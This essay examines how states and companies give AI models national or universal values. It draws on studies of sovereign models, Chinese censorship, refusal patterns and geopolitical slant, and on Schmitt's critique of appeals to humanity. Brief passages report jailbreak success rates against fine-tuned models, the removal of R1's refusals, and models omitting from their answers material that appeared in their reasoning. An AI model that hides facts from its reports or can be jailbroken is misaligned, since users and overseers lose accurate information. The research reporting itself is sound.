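The Trump administration used more openly national language in a plan it published on the day of the order. The plan, archived in the AI policy collection AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for America to have "leading open models founded on American values". Anyone may download and modify open models. The administration thought they might become global standards in parts of business and research, and saw "geostrategic value" in that possibility. It also wanted to export American chips, models and standards to allies, and instructed its diplomats to oppose international codes of conduct whose "cultural agendas" conflict with American values.

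The passages that invoke American values mention free speech and objective truth but don't give a full list, as the Chinese Communist Party does with its twelve values. A developer building a model around American values would have to guess whether they include a right to own guns, or which party's idea of equality to follow. The administration also planned to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". In the same list of actions, it told the national standards institute to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

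Nothing in the order's two principles, as OMB words them, is specifically American. Someone in Brazil or Japan could also want a model that reports facts accurately and admits uncertainty. The plan, however, presents its values as American. The two documents are consistent if officials believe that truth and free speech are American values that everyone should share.

The label starts to matter when truth and national interest conflict. Suppose a federal agency's model concludes, on good evidence, that an American air strike killed more civilians than the military admitted. Under the truth-seeking principle, it should report this. If officials suspended the model for "unsolicited ideological content", they would be enforcing a particular target they had not declared. Leaving it in use would be fairly strong evidence for their universal claim.

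The wording of Trump's order falls between openly ideological values and a claim to serve all humanity. It makes a universal claim about truth and neutrality, but the only ideas it names as dogma are ones associated with his political opponents. The words "such as" allow an agency to object to nationalist or religious dogma as well, but a vendor who wants to keep a contract can see that the president is more worried about bias toward his opponents' ideas.

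### When a company chooses the values

Private developers can also give an AI particular values. For example, a company could sell a chatbot that answers moral questions according to Catholic teaching, and advertise this on its home page. A Catholic who wants such advice could subscribe, and if she later disagreed with the church about contraception, she could cancel and use another chatbot. She wouldn't have that alternative if the state mandated particular values for the AI in all public services.

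Her freedom depends on knowing the product's values and having alternatives. Not everyone who uses the chatbot has that freedom. If her son's school adopted it for all pupils, he would get Catholic answers without having chosen them, even though no government had required it.

The American order allows some uses of this product even within the government. An army chaplain could ask it for the Catholic view of a soldier's dilemma, because the order permits ideological judgements that a user requests. But an agency that used it to explain welfare rules to the public would have a problem under the order if the answers included church doctrine without disclosure.

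| Case | Beneficiaries | Value source | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Sovereign AI fund | British companies and the public | Left to the companies | The companies, with the state as a part-owner |
| Latam-GPT | People in Latin America and the Caribbean | None declared; Meta's model and regional data both contribute | The developers, and anyone who adapts a copy |
| Russian "sovereign" and "national" models | Russian developers and the state | None in the definitions | Russian developers, under rules still to come |
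| American procurement rules | Federal agencies and the people they serve | The president's two principles | The developers, though agencies can reject or suspend a model |
| Open models under the Action Plan | American businesses and users abroad | "American values", without a list | The developers, and anyone who downloads a copy |
| The imagined Catholic chatbot | Its subscribers | Church teaching | The company |

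Open models are an odd way to promote one nation's values, because the developer gives up control of the copies that others download. A ministry in another country could download a model founded on American values, retrain it on its own state media, and offer it to citizens under a new name, and the American developer could do little about it.

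## Do models built for one nation carry the values declared for them?

A government that declares values for its AI still has to get them into a model, and researchers can test whether it has succeeded. Most of the evidence concerns China, which has declared its values in the most detail. Studies of other countries' models often measure how well a model knows its home country, which is an easier test.

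### What home-grown models know about their countries

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten large language models (LLMs) in six languages. A model counted as sovereign if a domestic institution had built it with local data as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred models. The test used 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions for each language, from sources such as naturalization tests, school exams and civil service exams. One question asked which of four festivals was not a major holiday under Korea's Joseon dynasty. The table compares home-grown models with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

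| Language | Home-grown model | Correct answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | 85% | 82% |
| French | Mistral-123B (Mistral AI) | 95% | 98% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX (Naver) | 72% | 88% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B (SCBX) | 46% | 73% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B (AI Sweden) | 61% | 95% |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o. The Thai and Nordic models are much smaller than the others in the table, so it is fairer to compare them with Llama3-8B, the Meta model their developers started from. Llama3-8B scored about one point higher than each, so the local training had not improved their exam results. Local training looks more useful in Korea, where HyperClovaX beat the large French and Chinese models by at least 14 points.

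Chae and colleagues also had 15 native speakers rate answers to questions about topics such as etiquette, taboos and food, without telling them which model had written each answer. On a five-point scale for cultural fit, GPT-4o scored 4.8 in Korean and HyperClovaX scored 4.3. In Norwegian, GPT-4o scored 5.0 and the Nordic model scored 1.8. With so few raters across six languages, small differences mean little, and all the models are now old. The tests also measure knowledge more than values. A model may correctly identify the parts of the body Thais regard as sacred and still give advice that doesn't take this into account.

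Chae and colleagues also tested the models' safety by combining ten harmful requests with 75 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These attacks succeeded 15.6% of the time against Llama3-8B, and two to three times as often against the Thai and Nordic models made from it. The researchers used only one attack tool, but because these models share a starting point, the local training probably caused much of the difference. The national content of that training may not be the cause, since earlier research had found that fine-tuning in general can weaken a model's defences.

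### Indonesian answers to Indonesian dilemmas

A better test of values is to ask citizens and models to make the same hard choices. Indonesia's state ideology, Pancasila, has five principles: belief in one God, humanity, national unity, democracy and social justice. For *Pancasila-Dilemmas*, Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues (2026) collected news stories from 2024 in which such values conflict. GPT-4o turned the stories into questions with four possible decisions, and two native speakers checked the results. A group of 185 Indonesians answered the remaining 1,834 questions, with five people answering each one, and fifty models answered the same questions. The main score is the share of the five respondents who made the same choice as the model.

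GPT-5.4 did best, at 51.5%. Supryadi and colleagues interpret scores of around 50% as substantial misalignment with the Indonesian public, but the respondents disagreed so much that even a model that always picked the most popular answer would have scored only 61.6%. This implies that two Indonesians who answered the same question agreed less than half the time on average. GPT-5.4 therefore matched a typical respondent slightly more often than another Indonesian would have, so its score is poor evidence of misalignment.

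Training on local data helped only slightly. The Indonesian model Sahabat-AI scored 49.0%, compared with 48.4% for Gemma 2, the model it was built on. Some low scores may not reflect values, because Supryadi and colleagues cut off each model's output after eight tokens (words or pieces of words). With one prompt, the very small model Qwen-3.5-0.8B scored 1.2%. Random guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model presumably often failed to name an option.

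### A model trained on China's official positions

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Alignment*, set out to give a model official values directly. Their model, VC-LLM, is supposed to follow China's positions on sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity. They started with a small version of Llama 3 that already had extra training in Chinese and trained it further in three stages:

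1. It learned from 33.7 gigabytes of text, including official news, government websites, regulations and books.
2. They fine-tuned it on questions with approved answers and on objectionable statements with rebuttals. In one example, the statement claims that Pakistan is neutral about Taiwan, and the rebuttal insists that Pakistan firmly supports China. Some answers came straight from foreign ministry spokespeople.
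3. Three other models produced 64,238 more examples. An "attacker" wrote provocative questions, an "actor" with instructions always to adhere to the Chinese position answered them, and a "critic" threw out answers that were evasive, incomplete or out of line with the values.

A fourth model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, graded answers to 174 questions from 0 to 5 according to "the mainstream ideology and values in China". An answer that fully took China's side earned 5 points and a neutral one 3. VC-LLM averaged 4.80 in Chinese and 4.59 in English, while GPT-4o averaged 2.86 and 2.10. Before the third stage, VC-LLM scored 3.72 and 2.06, so that stage accounts for most of its success in English. The same training raised Qwen2.5-7B's own English score from 3.31 to 4.87.

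So it seems a determined developer can get a small model to state official positions reliably. The judge was closely related to two of the models that made the training data, which could have favored VC-LLM, but human graders matched its scores exactly in about 87% of cases. The grading scale is a bigger problem. It gives 1 point both to answers that completely contradict China's values and to answers that are false, so readers can't tell from a low score which fault an answer had. An accurate but neutral answer can't earn more than 3. On the 1969 border clash with the Soviet Union at Zhenbao Island, VC-LLM got the time and place of the fighting wrong and still averaged 3.75, ahead of GPT-4o's 3.50.

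VC-LLM's answers also flatly denied any oppression of human rights in Xinjiang, whereas GPT-4o's had described possible crimes against humanity there. Gao and colleagues treat the denial as a success. Their test measures how closely answers match the state's positions on disputed topics and leaves out most of the twelve core socialist values, including integrity and friendliness.

### Refusals and omissions in Chinese models

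Ordinary Chinese chatbots have a different purpose from VC-LLM, and researchers have mostly studied what these chatbots refuse to discuss. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each up to 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time.

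The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals, and tended to make more serious errors. Between 8% and 22% of their answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model's answer about internet regulation left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Another's described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. However, the error rates of the two groups overlap, and a lack of knowledge can explain some mistakes.

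Pan and Xu tested whether differences in training text or technical skill could explain the refusals. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger. That gap narrowed considerably on 30 less sensitive questions about China. Both results fit deliberate restriction better than a general weakness of Chinese models. ChatGLM, which refused least, also came out before China's Interim Measures took effect, though its academic origins might explain its openness. The study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals. Only two of its nine models date from 2025, and Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June 2023.

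A newer experiment, reported in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of these problems by changing only the names of the cities and the government in otherwise identical requests. The researchers wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, setting each activity in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about foreign countries and 29% of those about invented places. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the city was Chinese.

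General caution can't explain this pattern, because the model and the activity stay the same. American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, but their rates were far lower, at 23% for China and almost none for other places. In a separate comparison of political and non-political harmful requests, Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Chinese and American models as groups. So the better evidence of a political pattern is how each model treats different countries.

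The language of the request changed how the models withheld help. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusals between China and foreign countries shrank by 42 percentage points. But 23% of the answers to political requests in Chinese were evasive, such as those that sent the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting evasive answers as failures to help widened the gap again, but it remained smaller than in English. The grading of the answers in Chinese was still preliminary.

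### Training or filters?

A chatbot may refuse a question because the model learned to do so in training or because a separate filter blocked it. The difference matters to anyone who downloads an open model, because a filter on the developer's servers is not included in the download. The experiment by Liu and colleagues can't distinguish between these causes.

Some studies have detected filtering. According to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of 200 prompts containing claims critical of China before its Kimi K3 model could respond. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports a similar case with an older model, Kimi K2.6, which refused 20 questions as "high risk" when the testers used Moonshot's own service but answered all of them when the same requests went through an intermediary.

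An audit of DeepSeek's R1 model, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), also points to filters. On 100 questions about topics sensitive in China, R1's answers diverged clearly from those of a group of mostly Western models, while answers from the version that Amazon hosts did not. On 100 questions about sensitive American topics, neither version diverged.

Other evidence points to training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Naseh and colleagues that R1's censorship persists across languages and carries over to distilled models, which are trained to imitate its answers. A filter on a company's servers probably wouldn't have that effect. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity in R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 and labels it "Chinese government alignment". *Six misconceptions about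 large language models* (2026) reports that independent groups have altered R1's parameters so that it answers political questions without refusing and keeps most of its other abilities.

Omissions are harder to trace. DeepSeek's service returned an error or an empty reply for only 12 of the 646 sensitive topics in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). But the final answers often left out material that had appeared in the model's reasoning, especially material about the government or mobilizing people. A filter that blocks whole answers can't remove only part of one, so these omissions more likely come from training.

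R1 therefore probably has both mechanisms. The Amazon result is still puzzling, because a copy of the model should keep whatever R1 learned in training. Amazon may have hosted an altered version, or the test may have missed the remaining restrictions.

Training text can also slant a model without any censorship by its developer. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* found that answers in Chinese were more favorable to China's leaders, and training text may be the reason. In a Fortune article about AI models and Chinese censorship, Osmonbekov (2026) names GPT-4o and Claude Opus as models with such a slant. Both are American, and no Chinese regulator reviews them before release.

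### Declared values and actual behaviour

The restrictions on Chinese models don't match the declared values well. Patriotism is a core socialist value, and Article 4 of the Interim Measures does not forbid peaceful support for the government. Yet the four Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested often refused lawful, peaceful requests that supported the government. They refused 24% of these requests when the user only wanted to express an opinion, and 54% when the user wanted to organize other people.

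The same models refused 42% of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often left even harsh criticism alone and concentrated on posts that could lead people to act together, partly because rulers can learn from criticism what is going wrong. A chatbot that refuses to help write the criticism doesn't give them that information. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may refuse too much because refusing too little would have worse consequences for them, but they can't rule out that the refusals are side effects of ordinary safety training or of the training text.

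Models can also have political restrictions that nobody declared for them. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, very often refused Russian-language questions about political figures, although Russia's AI law defines national models without naming any values. Some of these refusals may not reflect political restrictions, because the count includes answers in which a model said it did not know the person.

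### Official values and citizens' values

A benchmark can also measure the values of a nation's government or media instead of the nation's own. *Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ju and colleagues, 2025) introduced NaVAB, a test built from news published in China, the United States, Britain, France and Germany. GPT-4 extracted statements of value from the articles, and the researchers removed those that deviated strongly from each source's dominant view, which excluded much of the disagreement among citizens. The Chinese texts come from the foreign ministry, the People's Daily, the party's study app and Hong Kong government press releases. The American ones come from CNN and the New York Times, and the British ones from the BBC. NaVAB therefore measures agreement with the party-state in China's case and with a few news organizations in the others.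 It also distinguishes poorly between national models. When models chose between an official Chinese statement and its opposite, GPT-4 picked the official one 92% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B 87%. When they answered in their own words, even the best model agreed with the Chinese statements about 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

The Indonesian study, which compares models with ordinary citizens, offers weak evidence that official and popular values differ. Supryadi and colleagues asked each question twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to answer as a citizen guided by Pancasila. The instruction lowered many models' agreement with the respondents, but the effect was inconsistent. GPT-5.4's agreement fell slightly, from 51.5% to 50.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 42.5% to 50.4%. They suspect that the models understand Pancasila poorly. It may also be that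 Indonesians don't consult the state ideology when they face a dilemma at work or at home.

None of these studies compares Chinese models with a survey of Chinese citizens. Many citizens may agree with the state about Taiwan but disagree with it about how much criticism a chatbot should allow. VC-LLM's high scores can't show whether its answers match citizens' views, because its judge applied the official view throughout.

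### Questionnaires and tasks

A model that gives the expected answer on a questionnaire may still act differently when someone asks for help. Liu and colleagues found this when they asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four models completed the exercise, and they classified 95% of the purely critical requests as not mobilizing anybody. They could evidently make the distinction, but the refusals did not follow it.

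When Supryadi and colleagues let models write their own solutions to the Indonesian dilemmas instead of choosing from four options, most models proposed some form of cooperation, often in more than 75% of their answers. The citizens' choices were spread more evenly among cooperating, compromising, giving way, avoiding the conflict and insisting on the rules. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the citizens had chosen from fixed options. Even so, a shopkeeper who asked one of these models about a dispute with a neighbour would probably get advice to seek a solution that pleased everyone, whatever the model had picked in the multiple-choice test.

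Political restrictions sometimes affect tasks unrelated to politics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. In the financial benchmark, three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the state-owned company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Such refusals were rare. Eight Chinese models produced 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts, and no non-Chinese model refused any question.

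The testers could see those 18 refusals. But a model carrying out a long task as an agent, with little supervision, could leave a politically awkward fact out of a report without refusing anything. None of these studies tests models on such tasks.

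## Do claims to serve all humanity hide particular interests?

Companies offer general-purpose models such as ChatGPT in most of the world, and OpenAI says that its AI should benefit all of humanity. Critics often suspect that such universal claims mainly serve the people who make them. The German jurist Carl Schmitt famously expressed this suspicion when writing about wars between states.

### Schmitt's argument

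Schmitt made the argument in *The Concept of the Political* (1932), a short book whose first version dates from 1927, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A group is political if it can decide who its enemies are and is prepared to fight them. Politics therefore needs at least two such groups.
2. Humanity includes everyone, and an enemy "does not cease to be a human being". Humanity as such therefore has no enemy, "at least not on this planet", and cannot wage war.
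3. States still fight wars in humanity's name. Since humanity can't be a party to a war, a particular state must be doing the fighting, and it is taking a universal concept away from its opponent.
4. A state that identifies itself with humanity can deny that its opponent is human and declare him an outlaw. This can make the war extremely inhuman.

Schmitt thought that a war for humanity makes the enemy a monster to destroy, whereas in an ordinary war it is enough to drive him back behind his own borders. His example is the philosopher Francis Bacon, who held that nature itself had outlawed certain peoples, such as American Indians, because they ate human flesh. Schmitt remarks that the Indians of North America "were then exterminated", and that a people might one day be outlawed just for failing to pay its debts. He sums up his suspicion as "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat", which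 he describes as a somewhat modified remark of Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, the nineteenth-century French anarchist.

Schmitt's argument is weakest where he concludes that a state fighting in humanity's name must be misusing the word. Suppose a villager keeps setting fire to barns, and his neighbours lock him up. He is still a villager, but the neighbours can truthfully say they acted for the village, because everyone depends on the barns. A state could likewise fight to stop an enemy from releasing a plague that would kill people everywhere. Its enemies would be human, but it would still be defending an interest that all humans share. Schmitt's definitions cannot settle whether a state that claims to fight for humanity is cheating, because that depends on the state's motives and conduct.

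Schmitt joined the Nazi Party on 1 May 1933. The next year he published a defence of Hitler's political murders, and in 1936 he demanded that German law be cleansed of the "Jewish spirit". This record doesn't refute the argument he had published earlier, which readers have to judge on its reasoning. But the regime he served denied human standing to millions of people in the name of one race, which shows that a cause that openly serves one group can lead to the inhumanity Schmitt blamed on appeals to humanity.

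Not all of Schmitt's argument applies to AI, since a company that trains a chatbot is not at war with anyone, but his observation that no political body corresponds to humanity is still useful. Humanity can't own a data centre or retrain a model, so some particular group has to do it. Even coherent extrapolated volition, which would follow the corrected wishes of everyone alive, needs programmers to start it. Schmitt asks who would hold the "frightening power" of a worldwide economic and technical organization, and a universal AI raises the same question about who controls it.

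### Origin, content and use

People who call a universal claim a disguise may be making any of three charges, which need different evidence.

| Charge | What it alleges | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A particular group devised the claim | Records of who wrote it and what they drew on |
| Content | The claim, or a product built on it, favors some people's interests or values | Comparisons between groups or countries, and a reason to think the differences unfair |
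| Use | Someone invokes the claim to gain power | The person's plans and conduct, especially where keeping to the claim would be costly |

Suppose a Danish company writes rules for an AI that decides which hospital patients to treat first, and advertises them as fair to everyone. Its payroll records would be enough to prove the charge about origin, because they show who wrote the rules. To prove bias in the content, a critic would have to show, for example, that the rules rank Danish patients above equally sick foreigners. Even if the rules were fair, the company might lobby to make them compulsory so that every hospital had to buy a licence. The charge about use would then be true despite the rules' fairness.

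Schmitt's argument is mostly about use, while the complaint from Leslie Teo of AI Singapore about a "West Coast American bias" in Western models is about content. It is easy to confuse these charges, usually by proving the origin of a claim and then treating the charges about its use and content as proven too.

### The local origins of universal claims

The charge about origin is the easiest to prove for AI. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) note in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* that English made up 93% of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020 and 2021. OpenAI also built a dataset to align outputs with human rights principles, and 74% of the people who rated those outputs were American citizens.

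A claim that originates in one place can still be true everywhere. In the 1840s a doctor in Vienna found that fewer mothers died after childbirth if doctors washed their hands, and washing hands works just as well in Lagos. Moral claims are harder to check, because no mortality figures can show how much adult children owe their parents. The best available substitute may be to see whether people from other traditions accept a claim when they are free to object.

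The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, went through something like this test. Eleanor Roosevelt of the United States chaired the drafting committee. John Humphrey, a Canadian lawyer, wrote the first draft, and René Cassin of France reworked it. Peng Chun Chang, a Chinese diplomat who drew on Confucian thought, opposed wording that would have based human rights on God or nature. Charles Malik, a Lebanese philosopher, also played a large part in the debates, and Hansa Mehta of India got "all men" in the first article changed to "all human beings". Forty-eight states voted for the Declaration, none voted against it, and eight abstained, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

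This history makes it hard to dismiss the Declaration as purely Western, but it doesn't prove that the Declaration is universally valid. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote, and both Chang and Malik had studied at American universities. Johnson and colleagues mention that critics still accuse the Declaration of privileging Western liberal values. Even so, a company whose own staff write its model's principles can't point to a comparable process.

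### What models presented as general favor

To show that a model's content is biased, researchers need something to compare it with. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared models with each other in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without revealing that they were interested in moral judgements. In a new conversation, each model then rated on a five-point scale how favorably its own description portrayed the figure. The researchers had tagged the figures with causes, such as support for the European Union, to work out which causes each model tended to favor.

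The ratings varied with both the language of the question and the developer's region. Western models rated figures associated with equality, peace and minority groups relatively favorably, while models from Arabic countries, which differed most from the rest, rated them relatively unfavorably. Language and region together made a bigger difference than either did alone, which Buyl and colleagues illustrate by comparing Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher, while the Chinese models rated most Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders higher. Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favorable to figures with progressive causes, and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was more favorable to figures associated with national sovereignty.

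Despite the title of their paper, Buyl and colleagues did not investigate why the models differ. The models date from 2024, and Westerners, especially Americans, are overrepresented among the figures the models described. Buyl and colleagues also decline to call any model biased, because they regard neutrality itself as a cultural and ideological idea. Their position is consistent, but it means their results can't show which models are unfair. If one model describes a dictator warmly and another describes his prisons, the second description may be more accurate.

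Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared models with people instead. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires, one on moral foundations and one on general values. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, which seems to contradict the idea that models reflect their creators. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, reduced this skew only slightly.

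The two findings may both be right, because they concern different subjects. A Chinese developer has strong reasons to control what its model writes about Hong Kong activists, and much less reason to adjust the model's answers on loyalty or fairness. Those answers could then keep the slant of the training text, so a model might follow Beijing's position on politics while its answers about family life reflect American values.

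Newer models lean the same way when they give personal advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) audited GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini on ten personal dilemmas in ten countries, scoring 840 answers against the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs. On average the models were more individualist than the people surveyed, with gaps of 1.85 points on the study's scale in Nigeria and 0.82 in India. In Japan they were 0.43 points less individualist than the public, apparently because they repeated an old stereotype of Japanese culture. The individualist slant was strongest on marriage and gender roles, and it reversed on questions about authority at work.

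Whether such a gap is unfair depends on what a user should get. Suppose a woman in Lagos asks a chatbot whether to take a job that her husband's family opposes. A model that matched the average Nigerian answer would represent her country better. But she may be asking because she disagrees with the people around her, in which case the average answer would serve her worse. The audit shows that the models are not a neutral average of humanity. A critic who calls that a bias against Nigerians would also have to argue that advice should follow the national average.

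*Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) avoids this problem by having four models rate the same economic and security policies and changing only who supported them. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini gave substantially lower ratings when the supporter was China or Russia than when it was the United States or the European Union. The Chinese model DeepSeek mostly did not, but when asked for a short justification along with the score, it also rated policies supported by China or Russia much lower. The models often treated Western support as a sign of credibility, and Chinese or Russian support as a sign of surveillance or geopolitical risk.

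Who sponsors a policy can matter when judging it. If a policy would let its sponsor run another country's telephone network, it makes sense to ask how that sponsor has treated private data. The same question should apply to an American sponsor with a record of surveillance abroad. A model that raises this concern about only one side is either biased or relying on evidence it should state.

Such slants don't always favor the developer's home country. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests for help in shifting power between countries, and reports a geopolitical bias that disappeared when the countries were neutral. The bias pointed in the same direction in American and Chinese models, though the researchers had expected it to depend on where the developer was based.

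### How the slant gets in

A model can pick up a slant from its training text by accident, but the developer is more likely to be responsible for a slant that comes from later training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven open models before and after the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots. Each model had to choose between two countries in a series of matched scenarios. After fine-tuning, six of the seven had shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region. The French company Mistral's model favored France only when the questions were in French.

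Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in this later training. That is probably too strong as a general rule, because *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which training text alone had a large effect. The researchers further trained Llama 2, an older Meta model, on news that the Chinese government had scripted. After only 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The researchers also found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a popular open dataset shared long passages with state-coordinated media, as did up to 24% of those mentioning certain political leaders or institutions. Even a slant from later training may be unintended, since people who rate answers may favor their own country without noticing.

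In 2021, Johnson and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-3 to summarize texts whose values differ from those common in the United States. The experiment gives some indication of how training text affects a model before developers have done much to correct it. That model no longer exists, so the results are historical.

One text was an Australian firearms law that makes owning a gun a privilege, subject to public safety. Four of six summaries preserved this view reasonably well, but one warned of "the end of the right to self-defense" and urged Australians to ask their representatives to vote against the bill. In another text, the French feminist Simone de Beauvoir mocks men who want to conquer women. Six of nine summaries lost the passage's original values, and one of these became dating advice about why women find dangerous men attractive. A third text was a speech by Angela Merkel,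 the German chancellor, defending the admission of refugees. Half of its 20 summaries departed from her values, and one favored limiting immigration.

Johnson and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and don't claim they are representative. Some of the changes may simply be mistakes, since the model also produced nonsense and repeated itself. The model better preserved the values in documents from the United Nations and its cultural agency UNESCO, which Johnson and colleagues attribute to wording that many countries had negotiated. If so, that would support universal claims that are drafted together. These texts may also have been more common in the model's training data, or closer to the values it already tended to reproduce.

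This evidence supports a limited version of the charge about content. Models that companies present as general do favor some countries and values, but which ones they favor depends on the task, the language and the developer. The evidence also has little bearing on OpenAI's mission, because someone can benefit from a chatbot even if she disagrees with its answers about marriage.

### "Democratic AI" on American terms

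OpenAI has also spoken of democracy while seeking an advantage for the United States. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries, a program to help other countries build AI infrastructure on "democratic AI rails". The program grew out of Stargate, an American data-centre project the company had announced with President Trump. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reports that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI.

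In the announcement, which the blog post *Authoritarian versions of AI used to consolidate power* quotes at length, OpenAI gives examples of what it means by "democratic". People should be free to choose how they work with AI, governments should not use it to amass control, and companies should compete freely. A Korean or Brazilian developer could meet all these conditions. But OpenAI also wrote that working closely with the American government was "the best way to advance democratic AI".

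A separate document about the program's security is more explicit. It commits OpenAI to keeping its lead in technology, building a coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", and keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* says the company wants AI in the hands of as many people as possible, and a few lines later describes helping "allies and partners" to build on "US-led rails". That phrase, "allies and partners", leaves out people in other countries, such as China.

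So there is good evidence that OpenAI uses universal language while pursuing national advantage, but weaker evidence that it is hiding anything, since the company published these aims itself. Its defenders could also argue that American leadership is the best way to spread AI that respects people's freedom. Testing that defence requires cases where democracy and American advantage conflict, such as a democratic country choosing a domestic model over OpenAI's, which would help democracy but reduce American advantage, or an autocratic country buying an American model, which would have the reverse effect.

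In May 2025, OpenAI announced its first partnership under the OpenAI for Countries program, with the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. A defender could say that the partnership keeps the Emirates from relying on Chinese technology and gives Americans some influence there. That may be true, but then "democratic" describes who builds the AI more than who governs the people using it.

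Schmitt's argument partly fits this case. Unlike "all of humanity," "democratic AI" has an opponent, which OpenAI named. His warning about inhumanity fits less well, because OpenAI did not suggest that people under autocratic governments were less than human.

### When excluded people make the claim

One of Schmitt's own examples counts against his claim that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat. He concedes that people in the eighteenth century used the idea of humanity to attack the privileges of the aristocracy, which he takes as confirmation that the word is a weapon. But someone can gain from a claim without cheating. A peasant who told his lord that they were equally human was right, even though he stood to gain from saying so.

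People excluded from universal claims have also used those claims against the people who wrote them. The Declaration of Independence holds that all men are created equal, but its main author, Thomas Jefferson, owned slaves. On 5 July 1852, the day after Independence Day, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, told a mostly white audience in Rochester, New York, that the holiday was theirs and not his. He praised the Declaration's principles rather than dismissing them as worthless or meant only for white people, and he condemned the country for failing to apply them to the enslaved.

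All three charges were true of the Declaration in some form. Slaveholders had helped to write it, Americans had read it as excluding black people, and its signers had used it to win power for themselves. Douglass could accept all this and still hold his audience to the principle of equality. The speech did not free anyone by itself, and slavery ended only after a civil war. But the speech shows that the people who write a universal claim can't permanently decide whom it covers, which is one reason even a hypocritical claim may have some value.

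Schmitt's complaint also depends on a universal claim. If it is wrong to deny an enemy's humanity, whoever the enemy is, then at least one moral claim holds for everyone. He could answer that he was only describing how states behave, not condemning it. In that case his argument gives people a reason to expect a company to misuse the word "humanity", but no reason to object when it does.

His suspicion is still a good reason to ask for evidence before believing a company or government that claims to speak for everyone. The evidence against OpenAI's claim includes slanted answers and a published plan for American leadership. Evidence for it would include models that treat countries alike when only the country's name is changed, and decisions that help people elsewhere even when they disadvantage the company or the United States.

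## Is declared partiality more honest than a universal claim?

One company announces that its chatbot upholds core socialist values. Another advertises a chatbot for all humanity, although it trained the model on one country's ideas about manners and government. The company that named its values seems the more honest of the two. But someone who calls a developer honest may have any of four tests in mind:

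- Publication: the developer tells the public whose values the AI serves.
- Accuracy: the AI actually has the values that the developer describes.
- Sincerity: the developer means the description and isn't using it as a cover.
- Truthfulness: the AI tells its users the truth and doesn't mislead them by leaving things out.

A declared target passes the test of publication by definition, but it can fail any of the others. If a developer announces Indonesian values but training hardly changes the model, the declaration fails the test of accuracy, even if the developer is sincere.

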